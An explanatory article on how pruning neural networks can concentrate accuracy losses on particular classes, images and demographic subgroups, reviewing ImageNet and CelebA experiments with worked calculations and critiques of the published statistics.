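# How pruning a neural network can widen accuracy gaps between demographic subgroups in image classifiers

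## Pruning, subgroup accuracy and how an average can hide a loss

Pruning shrinks a neural network by deleting some of its parameters, usually with further training to recover lost accuracy. Engineers prune networks to reduce the memory and arithmetic they need, which matters most on phones, cameras and other small devices. The technique dates from the late 1980s. A later revision of *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) puts the number of pruning papers between 2020 and 2024 at more than three thousand.

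Pruning is popular because it does surprisingly little harm to accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, pooled the results of 81 papers and found that many methods compress a network a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy. Light pruning sometimes raises accuracy. But overall accuracy is an average over everyone in the test set. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, asked whether the small overall loss might come from only a few kinds of image. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, reported losses concentrated in particular ethnic groups in a dataset of faces. Most of the experiments on this question date from 2019 to 2024 and used convolutional networks,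 the standard design for image classification at the time.

### How pruning works

A convolutional network turns the pixel values of an image into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its weights are numbers adjusted during training, and in the convolutional layers they are grouped into small blocks called filters. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, the notes for Stanford's CS231n course, gives the example of a filter 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 deep (for red, green and blue), which has 75 weights. The network slides the filter over the image, and at each position it multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 pixel values they cover, then adds up the products and a constant. The sums form a two-dimensional map with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, which in a first layer might be an edge or a blotch of colour. The next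 layer runs its own filters over the maps from all of this layer's filters, and so on up to the class scores. ResNet-50, a common classifier, has more than 23 million parameters.

Nearly all the methods that Blalock and colleagues surveyed follow one procedure:

1. Train the full network, the dense model, until it stops improving.
2. Give every weight a score for how much it seems to matter.
3. Set the lowest-scoring weights to zero and hold them there.
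4. Fine-tune the network, which means training the remaining weights further to win back lost accuracy.
5. Go back to step 2 until the network is small enough.

Pruning turns a dense model f(x; W) into f(x; M ⊙ W′), where M is a mask of ones and zeros with one entry per weight, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and W′ is the weights after fine-tuning. Some methods remove all the chosen weights at once and fine-tune once. Others gradually raise the share of zeros during training, as several of the subgroup experiments do.

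The simplest score is the weight's absolute value. Magnitude pruning uses this score and is based on the assumption that a weight close to zero has little effect on the output. The method is crude, but *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, a 2025 survey, still describes it as the most widely used and often surprisingly effective.

Gradient-based scores use the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to a weight w. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so to a first approximation the loss changes by −g × w, and the size of that product can serve as the score. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived a criterion of this kind in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. Gradient-based and magnitude scores can disagree about which weight to remove. Suppose one weight is 0.01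 with a slope of 5, and another is 0.5 with a slope of 0.02. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.01 weight because it is smaller, but gradient-based pruning removes the 0.5 weight because its product is 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the other.

A magnitude score needs no images after training, but a gradient score is computed from a set of images, so who appears in that set can affect which weights are kept. The approximation is also less reliable in a fully trained network, where the slope over all images is close to zero even when the slopes for separate groups are not, because those slopes cancel.

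Pruning methods also differ in how they set the threshold for removing weights. A layer-by-layer threshold removes the lowest-scoring share within each layer. A global threshold ranks all the weights in the network together, so some layers can lose far more than others. When Blalock and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, global thresholds gave higher accuracy for a given model size, while layer-by-layer thresholds gave higher accuracy for a given reduction in arithmetic.

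Deleting single weights, known as unstructured pruning, does the least harm to accuracy, but it leaves zeros scattered irregularly through the network, and ordinary processors can't easily skip them. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) note in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* that even removing 95% of the weights can barely speed up the network, or can slow it down.

Filter pruning avoids the problem by removing whole filters. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) score each filter by the sum of its absolute weights and delete those with the lowest scores. Deleting a filter also removes the map it produced and the parts of the next layer's filters that used that map. The result is an ordinary, narrower network that runs faster without special software. On VGG-16, an older, large network, trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images,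 they removed 64% of the parameters and 34% of the arithmetic, while test error went from 6.75% to 6.60%. The drawback is that removing a whole filter may discard useful weights along with useless ones.

Fixed patterns sit in between. In the 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. Mishra and colleagues at NVIDIA describe hardware that stores only the other two and can do the matrix arithmetic up to twice as fast. *RT-Lynx* (2026) lists 1:2 and 4:8 as the other patterns NVIDIA's chips support. All three patterns remove half the weights, far less than the 90% or more removed in some of the subgroup experiments.

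Papers express the amount of pruning in different ways, so the numbers need converting. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the new size. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so for a ratio r

sparsity = 1 − 1/r.

A compression ratio of 2 is a sparsity of 50%, a ratio of 4 is 75%, a ratio of 10 is 90% and a ratio of 100 is 99%. Small increases matter more at high sparsity, since going from 90% to 95% halves what is left of the network. Blalock and colleagues also complain that many papers use "compression ratio" for the share removed, and that "percent pruned" means the share removed in some papers and the share kept in others. Filter counts can also mislead. Halving the number of filters in two successive layers removes about three quarters of the weights in the later one, because its remaining filters also become half as deep.

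### Measuring what a subgroup loses

A subgroup is the set of images that share a demographic label, such as perceived gender or age band, or a combination of labels. If a classifier predicts whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, its recall for the blond class is the share of blond people it marks as blond. The false negative rate is the share of blond people it misses, which is one minus the recall. The false positive rate is the share of people without blond hair that it marks as blond.

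Accuracy combines the false positive and false negative rates, weighted by how common each class is. If 2% of a subgroup is blond, a model that never predicts "blond" for that subgroup has 98% accuracy but a false negative rate of 100%. Accuracy within a subgroup can therefore be misleading for much the same reason as accuracy over the whole dataset, so it helps to have the separate error rates as well.

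The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two subgroups under the same model. That alone can't tell us what pruning did, because the dense model may have had the same gap already. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, therefore compare each group with its own accuracy before pruning. For a group g,

loss of group g = (dense accuracy on g) − (pruned accuracy on g)

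excess accuracy gap of g = (loss of group g) − (loss on the whole dataset).

A positive excess gap means that pruning cost the group more than it cost the dataset as a whole. A negative one means that the group got off lightly or gained. To sum up a whole model in one number, Hashemizadeh and colleagues take the difference between the largest and the smallest group loss. (They call the loss of a single group its "accuracy gap", which invites confusion with the gap between two groups.)

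Tran and colleagues use a similar before-and-after comparison in their theory but apply it to the training loss. The two comparisons can give different results, because a model can become less confident about a group's images, which raises its training loss on them, without changing any predictions. Bias amplification is a different measure, of how far predictions exaggerate an association already present in the true labels.

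People who say that pruning is unfair may mean that the dense model was already unequal, that the pruned model has a wider gap, or that one group lost more accuracy than the average. The invented cases below, with two groups of equal size, show how some of these can be true while others are false.

| Invented case | Group A, dense to pruned | Group B, dense to pruned | Gap before and after | Excess accuracy gap |
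|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited gap | 95% to 93% | 85% to 83% | 10, then 10 points | A: 0, B: 0 |
| New gap | 90% to 89% | 90% to 80% | 0, then 9 points | A: −4.5, B: +4.5 |
| Narrowed gap | 95% to 88% | 85% to 84% | 10, then 4 points | A: +3, B: −3 |

With the inherited gap, the pruned model is less accurate for group B than for group A, but pruning did not cause the difference. With the narrowed gap, pruning reduces accuracy much more for group A, which leaves the two groups closer together than they were in the dense model. Whether that counts as harm depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing between the dense and pruned models for a product may care most about the group that ends up worst off, while someone studying pruning itself needs the excess gap.

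### Why overall accuracy can stay still

Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the images. This holds before pruning and after it, so if every image belongs to exactly one group it also holds for the change:

change in overall accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share × group's change in accuracy).

Here is an invented example. One group makes up 7% of the images, about the share that Tran and colleagues give for the smallest group in one of their datasets. Pruning costs this group 20 percentage points of accuracy, and the other 93% of the images gain 1.5 points. The overall change is

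0.07 × (−20) + 0.93 × 1.5 = −1.4 + 1.395 = −0.005 points.

In a test set of 20,000 images, 1,400 belong to the small group. After pruning, the model gets 280 more of those wrong and 279 more of the other 18,600 right. Overall accuracy falls by one image in 20,000, or 0.005 percentage points, while the small group's accuracy falls by 20 points. The small group's excess accuracy gap, which is its drop minus the overall drop, is 19.995 points.

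A subgroup's loss can go unnoticed even if the majority gains nothing. If the majority's accuracy doesn't change, the same 20-point loss lowers overall accuracy by 1.4 points, which many engineers would accept for a model a tenth of the size. For a group with 1% of the images, the drop would be 0.2 points. The identity also implies that the excess gaps, weighted by group share, always add up to zero, so a small group can have a very large excess gap while everyone else's is slightly negative.

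Accuracy measurements are also noisiest for small groups. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error from sampling is about 1.2 points for a group of 1,400 test images and about 5.5 points for a group of 70. Randomness in training adds further variation. Near the level of pruning at which accuracy starts to collapse, Blalock and colleagues got 88% accuracy with one random seed and 61% with another, using the same method and compression ratio of 16. A bad subgroup score from a single pruned model is therefore weak evidence that pruning harmed that subgroup. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models at each sparsity level for this reason.

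### Relative and absolute gaps

Even with perfect measurements, whether a gap has widened can depend on whether it is expressed in absolute or relative terms. Suppose, in another invented case, that one group's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and another's from 60% to 50%. Each group loses 10 points, so the absolute gap stays at 30 points and neither group has an excess accuracy gap. But the ratio of the higher accuracy to the lower rises from 1.5 to 1.6, so the relative gap has widened.

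Published measures give different results for this example. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) defines accuracy disparity as the largest logarithm of the ratio between two groups' accuracies, which here rises from about 0.41 to 0.47. The excess accuracy gap, which is a difference, stays at zero. The ratio of the worse-served group's error rate to the other group's falls from 4 (40% against 10%) to 2.5 (50% against 20%).

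Hooker and colleagues' null hypothesis is that pruning does not change the ratio of a class's recall to overall accuracy, but their statistical test compares the difference between the two. If overall accuracy fell from 80% to 72% and a class's recall from 40% to 36%, the ratio would stay at one half while the difference shrank from 40 points to 36. The null hypothesis would be true, but with enough models the test could still flag the class. This mismatch matters little when overall accuracy barely changes, and more at high sparsity.

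### The face datasets and their labels

All of these measures need a demographic label for every image. In the three face datasets that come up most often, the labels are judgements based on the photographs, not information supplied by the people in them.

CelebA, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 true-or-false labels, including "Male", "Young" and "Blond Hair". The dataset's makers credited the labels to a professional labelling company. According to *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), they later said that 50 paid annotators aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, had done the work in three months. As *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out, the labels don't record anyone's gender identity, and the documentation doesn't explain how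 the annotators settled ambiguous cases.

Some of the labels are hard to apply consistently. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently relabel 1,000 of the images. They disagreed on "Male" for 23 images, on "Blond Hair" for 101 and on "Young" for 169. A subgroup such as older men with blond hair depends on all three labels, so its membership is fairly uncertain. Using the same labels for the dense and pruned models helps when comparing them, but pruning may be more likely to change predictions for faces that people find hard to label.

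UTKFace has more than 20,000 face images from the internet, each labeled with an age from 0 to 116, a binary gender and one of five race codes: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others. According to AICIP, the group that distributes it, an algorithm called DEX estimated these labels and one human annotator checked them. "Others" includes Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people, so low accuracy in that category can't be attributed to any one population.

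Kärkkäinen and Joo chose FairFace's 108,501 images, mostly from the photo site Flickr, to balance seven race groups. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the race, gender and age group in each image. The researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed, then rechecked images where it differed from the prediction of a model trained on the first round of labels. Each face is assigned one race and one of two genders. Native Americans and Pacific Islanders are left out because the researchers found too few examples. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) uses "black-annotated" instead of "Black" as a reminder that the labels are outsiders' perceptions.

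## ImageNet: which classes and images a pruned network gets wrong

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, such as rock crabs, canoes and cradles, but none is a demographic group, so results on ImageNet can't show that pruning harms one group of people more than another. Hooker and colleagues used it to test something more basic, whether the small overall drop in accuracy from pruning is concentrated in particular classes and images.

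Classes also behave differently from subgroups because the network predicts classes. If a pruned network starts labelling canoes as paddles, for example, recall falls for canoes and may rise for paddles. The network has no output for a subgroup such as older women, who can appear in images from many classes.

### Thirty models at every level of pruning

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from random starting weights 30 times without pruning and 30 times at each of several sparsity levels from 30% to 90%. Each run took 32,000 steps, or about 90 passes through the training images. They used gradual magnitude pruning but kept updating the zeroed weights, so a weight removed by mistake could come back. They searched for the pruning schedule that kept overall accuracy highest.

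For each class and each model, they subtracted the model's overall accuracy from its recall on the class:

d = (recall on the class) − (overall accuracy).

The subtraction takes out any loss that all classes share. Each class then has 30 values of d from the dense models and 30 from the pruned ones. Hooker and colleagues compared the two sets with Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both have the same spread:

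t = (mean pruned d − mean dense d) / √(s₁²/30 + s₂²/30),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets. They counted a class as significantly shifted, up or down, if chance alone would give a t at least that far from zero no more than 5% of the time (p ≤ 0.05).

All the models classify the same 50 test images per class. The significance test therefore accounts for randomness in training but not in the choice of test images, so a few unusual images could cause a class to show a significant shift.

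### How many classes shift, and how many would by chance

The number of shifted classes grows quickly with sparsity, while accuracy falls by only about four points.

| Sparsity | Top-1 accuracy | Classes significantly shifted | Rough minimum after allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 19 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 126 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 339 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 618 |

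(Top-1 accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if the highest-scoring class is the right one.)

The last column is calculated from the published counts. Testing 1,000 classes at p ≤ 0.05 would flag about 50 even if pruning changed nothing, and Hooker and colleagues mention no correction for this. A rough correction is possible from the counts. At 50% sparsity, the test flagged 170 classes and left 830 unflagged. About 95% of unaffected classes should go unflagged, so at most 830 / 0.95, or 874, classes are unaffected. Chance would flag about 44 of those, which leaves at least 126 of the 170 that were not flagged by chance.

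By this calculation, the evidence at 30% sparsity is weak. The tests for different classes also share the same models, so the number of false positives could easily differ noticeably from 50. From 50% sparsity upwards, chance can't plausibly explain most of the shifts. But the counts don't measure the size of the shifts, and with 30 models in each group, even a fairly small shift can be statistically significant.

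The smaller CIFAR-10 dataset provides little further evidence. One of its ten classes shifted at 30% sparsity, one at 50%, none at 70% and two at 90%. Chance alone would produce one false result for every two sparsity levels tested. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the pruned network still had enough weights for such an easy task.

Some of the shifted ImageNet classes lost recall relative to the average, and others gained. The average loss was far larger than the average gain, so the harm is more concentrated than the benefit. This is possible because the changes in d, like the excess gaps of subgroups, must average out to zero. If 100 classes fall 9 points further than the average, the other 900 need to do only 1 point better than the average to offset them.

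A class can gain in d and still lose recall. Overall accuracy fell by 4.08 points at 90% sparsity, so a class whose recall fell by 3 points has a d of about +1. Moderate pruning fits Hooker and colleagues' description of pruning as cannibalizing a small subset of classes to preserve overall accuracy, but at 90% sparsity well over half of the classes had shifted in one direction or the other.

### Images on which dense and pruned models disagree

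To find out which images accounted for the shifts, Hooker and colleagues compared the most common prediction for each test image among the 30 dense models with the most common one among the 30 pruned models. An image is a pruning-identified exemplar, or PIE, if those two labels differ. Because this definition doesn't use the true label, a PIE isn't always an image that pruning made the network get wrong. The pruned models may have corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong label with another.

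| Sparsity | PIEs | Share of test images | Dense accuracy on PIEs | Dense accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,819 | 3.6% | 26.21% | 79.23% |
| 50% | 2,193 | 4.4% | 28.74% | 79.54% |
| 70% | 3,073 | 6.1% | 32.06% | 80.16% |
| 90% | 5,136 | 10.3% | 39.81% | 81.20% |

At 90% sparsity, PIEs made up 2.16% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 16.17% of those in CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. The CelebA figures are hard to reconcile. The reported accuracy on PIEs is 50.41%, so errors on PIEs alone would amount to about 8% of the whole test set, but both the dense and the pruned models misclassify only 5 to 6% of it.

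Hooker and colleagues conclude from dense networks' low accuracy on PIEs that these images are harder. They are, but this partly follows from how PIEs are defined. Suppose half of all dense networks would label a certain photograph "paddle" and half "canoe". Two sets of 30 dense networks would then disagree on the most common label about half the time, even without pruning. If the split were 70 to 30, they would disagree only about 2% of the time. Images that divide the dense networks, and on which accuracy is therefore low, can become PIEs by chance.

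Converting weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floats barely alters a model, and top-1 accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 76.65%. The conversion still produced 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning at 30% did. Hooker and colleagues describe training a separate population of models for each compression method, so most of these PIEs probably come from comparing two different sets of 30 models. If so, roughly 2,000 PIEs would appear even without pruning. The counts at 30% and 50% sparsity are close to that baseline, and the count at 90% is about 3,100 above it. Comparing two separate sets of 30 dense models would measure the baseline directly.

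The dense models' accuracy on the PIEs also fits this reading. It was 26.14% on the PIEs found at 10% sparsity, almost the same at 30%, and rose to 39.81% at higher sparsity. The PIEs found with light pruning seem to be mainly images that the dense models already disagreed on. Heavy pruning adds images that the dense models classified correctly more often, and these are better evidence that pruning does damage.

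### What the affected images look like

Eighty-five volunteers looked at 1,230 ImageNet pictures, a shuffled mix balanced between PIEs and other images, without knowing which were which.

| Volunteers' judgement | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or image too unclear to support it | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| More than one object in the picture | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
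| Abstract version of the object, such as a painting | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Corrupted image, such as blur or overlaid text | 13.72% | 14.37% |

The largest difference was in fine distinctions, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, and image corruption made no difference. The volunteers judged whether an image required a fine distinction by whether the three labels shown with it were very close in meaning, so their answers depended on the labels chosen as well as the image.

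Many of these changed predictions are not obviously errors. A picture of a canoe and a paddle has two reasonable labels, but ImageNet accepts only one. Where the official label is wrong, a prediction that differs from it may be right. Hooker and colleagues wonder whether making networks larger partly solves a problem that cleaner data would solve better.

Similar images are unstable even without pruning. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) called a training image "forgotten" if the network classified it correctly at one point in training and wrongly at a later one. On CIFAR-10, the images that networks forgot most often had unusual features or ambiguous content. When they randomly changed 20% of the labels, the relabelled images were among the most forgotten, and the networks either never learned each one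 or forgot it at least once. So a PIE may often be just a hard image whose prediction changes easily, whatever disturbs the network.

Hooker and colleagues also tested the pruned models on deliberately degraded images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 69.49% to 64.12% on brightened images and from 42.23% to 25.29% on images with impulse noise, which scatters wrong pixel values over the picture. Both losses are larger than the four points lost on clean images, so heavy pruning reduces accuracy more on images unlike those in training. A second test used 7,500 natural photographs that other researchers had selected because networks fail on them. Accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, a relative drop of 60%, but both figures are too close to zero for the drop to mean much.

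### Pruning compared with quantization

Quantization shrinks a network by keeping every weight but storing it less precisely. Hooker and colleagues tried float16 and two methods that store weights as 8-bit integers. The dynamic-range method converts the weights, and the fixed-point method makes the whole network run on integers, using 100 training images to set the scales. They quantized the networks after training and did not retrain them.

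| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Classes significantly shifted | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Fixed-point int8 | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| Dynamic-range int8 | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |

Hooker and colleagues compare the 119 classes shifted by fixed-point quantization with the 637 shifted by pruning at 90% sparsity, and suggest that quantization may be the better choice for sensitive tasks. But 90% sparsity compresses the network by a factor of 10, while going from 32 bits to 8 compresses it by a factor of 4, equivalent to 75% sparsity. At 70% sparsity, the nearest level they tested, pruning shifted 372 classes, still about three times as many as quantization.

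Quantization's advantage over pruning disappears at equal accuracy. Fixed-point quantization and 30% pruning both gave 76.46% accuracy, but quantization shifted more classes (119 against 68). Dynamic-range quantization and 50% pruning are close in both accuracy and number of shifted classes. Quantization seems to lose less total accuracy for a given network size, but there is no sign in these figures that it spreads a given loss more evenly.

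### Spare capacity and rare cases

Hooker and colleagues' explanation is that a dense network needs only a fraction of its weights for typical images and uses the spare capacity to represent rare and atypical ones. When pruning removes that capacity, accuracy drops first on the rare and atypical images.

There is a theoretical reason to expect networks to use capacity this way. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as a particular species of bird seen from a particular angle, most of them rare. Some will appear in the training set exactly once. If nothing else in the data gives away the label of that one image, the network can get it right only by memorising it. Feldman measures memorisation as

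mem(x) = P(correct on x after training with x) − P(correct on x after training without x).

Some one-off images are freaks or have wrong labels, and memorising them is useless. Others represent a subpopulation that will turn up again in new data. A single image doesn't reveal which kind it is, so a learner that wants the best accuracy has to memorise both. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong),

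where τ₁ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that appears once in the training set. In a worked case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about 17% of the examples are one-offs, and failing to fit them adds about 7 points of error.

Feldman says the theory explains why compression reduces accuracy more for less frequent subgroups. Feldman proves that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy, but gives only an informal argument that compression limits memorisation.

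To look for this kind of memorisation in practice, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. They gave each training image a memorisation score by comparing the models trained on it with those that weren't. About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for leaving out the same number of random images. Accuracy on 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, depended noticeably on at least one memorised training image, and for 1,298 of these it depended on only one. Feldman and Zhang predicted that compression would therefore hurt under-represented groups more, but they didn't compress any models.

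The effect of network size is less simple than the capacity explanation implies. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) measured memorisation in networks of different sizes, each trained from scratch. Average memorisation rose with size on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, it rose and then fell slightly because the larger networks could work out more of the labels without memorising them. Only 17.5% of the CIFAR-100 images had memorisation scores that kept increasing with size, and these were often images with several plausible labels or a wrong one. This resembles the human study's description of PIEs, and suggests that some of what a smaller network fails to memorise is not worth memorising.

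More recent experiments come closer to testing whether a network loses memorised cases first when parts of its weights are removed. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional network, on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. The network could fit those labels only by memorising them. The researchers then split the weights of two layers into components and removed those to which the average loss over many images was least sensitive. The share of random labels that the network reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

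This is good evidence that memorised labels can be stored in parts of the network that look unimportant on average. But Merullo and colleagues did not use magnitude pruning, and their memorised labels were noise, so removing them helped. A version of the experiment on a language model is closer to the case of rare but correct information. The same kind of edit hardly changed accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy by 78% on one of the rarest kinds, the names of companies' chief executives.

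*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports a similar result for actual pruning of language models. Removing attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, reduced how many training passages the models could reproduce from memory. The models largely kept their ability to predict ordinary text when the researchers chose the heads by their effect on that ability. Removing heads at random from GPT-2-XL reduced the number of reproduced passages even further but made the model far worse at predicting text.

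"Rare" can mean an unusual example of a common class or any example of an uncommon class, and the evidence differs for the two. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the PIE experiment on text classifiers, with eight pruning methods and 30 models per setting. PIEs were concentrated among the examples with the largest errors early in training, and they tended to be longer and harder to read. In the datasets where they checked, PIEs appeared in both common and uncommon classes, roughly in proportion to class size except in the most common classes. These results support the capacity explanation for unusual examples but not for uncommon classes.

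ImageNet can't show much about how pruning affects uncommon classes, because its classes are nearly equal in size. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used medical images, where the most common chest X-ray category had 507 times as many training examples as the rarest. They tried four pruning methods on two convolutional networks, at up to 95% sparsity, and performance generally fell earlier and further for the rarer conditions. Their untested hypothesis is that networks learn common diseases through many redundant features and rare ones through few.

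Their measure, the relative fall in average precision, also exaggerates the pattern at high sparsity. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the class's share of the images. Healthy X-rays make up 38% of the test set, so the score for that category can't fall much below 0.38 however badly pruning damages the network. The rarest category makes up about 0.3%, so it can lose nearly all of its score.

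None of these experiments tested whether the images that pruned networks get wrong are the ones that depended on memorised training examples. Researchers could test this using the memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang published for ImageNet, by comparing how often pruning changes predictions for the 1,462 test images linked to memorised examples and for other images that dense networks misclassify equally often.

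## CelebA hair colour: error rates by gender and age

CelebA has gender and age labels for every face, so researchers can use it to check whether pruning reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether a person in a photograph had blond hair, then compared error rates by gender and age before and after pruning. They concluded that pruning amplifies existing bias against underrepresented groups. In their figures, error rises more for older people than for younger people on every measure, but whether it rises more for men or for women depends on which error rate is used.

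### The experiment

Hooker and colleagues trained each network, a ResNet-18 (a smaller version of ResNet-50), for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 images, about 16 passes through the training set. They used gradual magnitude pruning, removing weights every 500 steps between steps 1,000 and 9,000. They trained 30 models at each of six sparsity levels from 30% to 99%, and 30 unpruned models. Their subgroup error rates are averages over 10 models.

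They chose hair colour because it is closely tied to gender in CelebA. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. ("Women" and "older people" here mean everyone without the "Male" and "Young" labels.)

Overall accuracy was 94.73% for the dense models, 94.81% at 50% sparsity, 94.07% at 90%, 93.39% at 95% and 90.98% at 99%. A model that never predicted "blond" would get 86.7% on the standard test set, based on the image counts in *ExMap* (2024). The dense models beat that by about 8 points, and pruning to 95% sparsity removes 1.3 of those points.

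### Gender as a cue for hair colour

The dense models' error rates were already very uneven between men and women. The models missed 62.65% of blond men but only 19.09% of blond women. They also wrongly marked 4.12% of non-blond women as blond, compared with 0.93% of non-blond men.

This pattern is expected if the model uses gender as a cue. The training set has about 3.1 non-blond women for every blond woman, but about 48 non-blond men for every blond man. Suppose a badly lit photograph shows a hair shade that is ten times as common among blond people as among others. If the person is a woman, the odds that she is blond are 10 to 3.1, or 76%. If the person is a man, they are 10 to 48, or 17%. A model trained for the best average accuracy should therefore call the woman blond and the man not blond, even if their hair looks identical. Such a model will tend to mislabel non-blond women as blond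 and blond men as non-blond.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) used this task to test whether networks rely on such misleading cues, and many later papers have done the same. A network can learn the cue without gender labels, from visible features. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point to beards, hairstyles, makeup and the shape of the chin and eyebrows. They trained a ResNet-18 on 800 CelebA images. Half showed blond people, 98% of them women. The network classified every training image correctly, including the eight of blond men. On new images, its accuracy was 86.9% overall but 40.6% for the combination of gender and hair colour with the lowest accuracy. It had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning to ignore gender.

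A more direct test found only a weak link between classifiers' "blond" and "male" scores. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) used an image generator to alter faces until a hair-colour classifier's "blond" score dropped, then checked whether a separate classifier's "male" score changed. On average, the male score rose by 0.052 for every 1.0 that the blond score fell. But even a weak cue may be enough to change the result in unclear cases, where most mistakes happen.

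Only 180 of the 7,715 men in the test set are blond, so a model that never labelled a man blond would have a total error of 2.33% for men. The dense models did slightly worse, at 2.37%.

### What pruning changed

The table gives the error rates of the dense models and of those pruned to 95% sparsity, with the relative change in brackets.

| Group | Total error | False positive rate | False negative rate |
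|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% to 6.61% (+24.63%) | 2.73% to 3.08% (+12.72%) | 22.03% to 29.57% (+34.22%) |
| Men | 2.37% to 2.95% (+24.49%) | 0.93% to 1.39% (+49.54%) | 62.65% to 67.92% (+8.41%) |
| Women | 7.15% to 8.92% (+24.67%) | 4.12% to 4.39% (+6.32%) | 19.09% to 26.78% (+40.30%) |
| Younger people | 5.17% to 6.23% (+20.64%) | 2.59% to 2.67% (+3.35%) | 21.35% to 28.57% (+33.83%) |
| Older people | 5.73% to 7.78% (+35.84%) | 3.18% to 4.32% (+36.02%) | 24.47% to 33.13% (+35.39%) |
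| Younger men | 2.28% to 2.47% (+7.96%) | 0.81% to 0.86% (+5.37%) | 60.45% to 66.02% (+9.21%) |
| Older men | 2.50% to 3.73% (+49.12%) | 1.12% to 2.25% (+101.88%) | 66.87% to 71.53% (+6.98%) |

This table omits younger and older women because the published columns for them wrongly duplicate those for all younger and all older people. The duplicated figures would put the dense models' error at 5.17% for younger women and 5.73% for older women, which is impossible if the error for all women is 7.15%. A rough reconstruction from the other columns suggests that total error rose from about 6.5% to 8% for younger women and from about 11% to 14% for older women. If so, older women had both the highest total error and the largest loss of accuracy.

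Hooker and colleagues emphasise the false positive rate, which rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning research, reports only these two figures from the CelebA experiment. They are relative increases, but a reader could easily mistake them for percentage points. In percentage points, the rate rose by 0.46 for men and 0.27 for women. The relative increase for men is so large mainly because their initial rate was so low.

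On the other measures, women do worse. Their false negative rate rose by 7.7 points and men's by 5.3. Total error rose by almost the same proportion for both, but the increase was 1.8 points for women and 0.6 for men. Overall accuracy fell by 1.31 points, so the excess accuracy gap is +0.46 for women and −0.73 for men.

| Gap between groups | Dense | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Total error, women minus men | 4.78 points | 5.97 points |
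| False positive rate, women minus men | 3.19 points | 3.00 points |
| False negative rate, men minus women | 43.56 points | 41.14 points |
| Total error, older minus younger | 0.56 points | 1.55 points |
| False positive rate, older minus younger | 0.59 points | 1.65 points |
| False negative rate, older minus younger | 3.12 points | 4.56 points |

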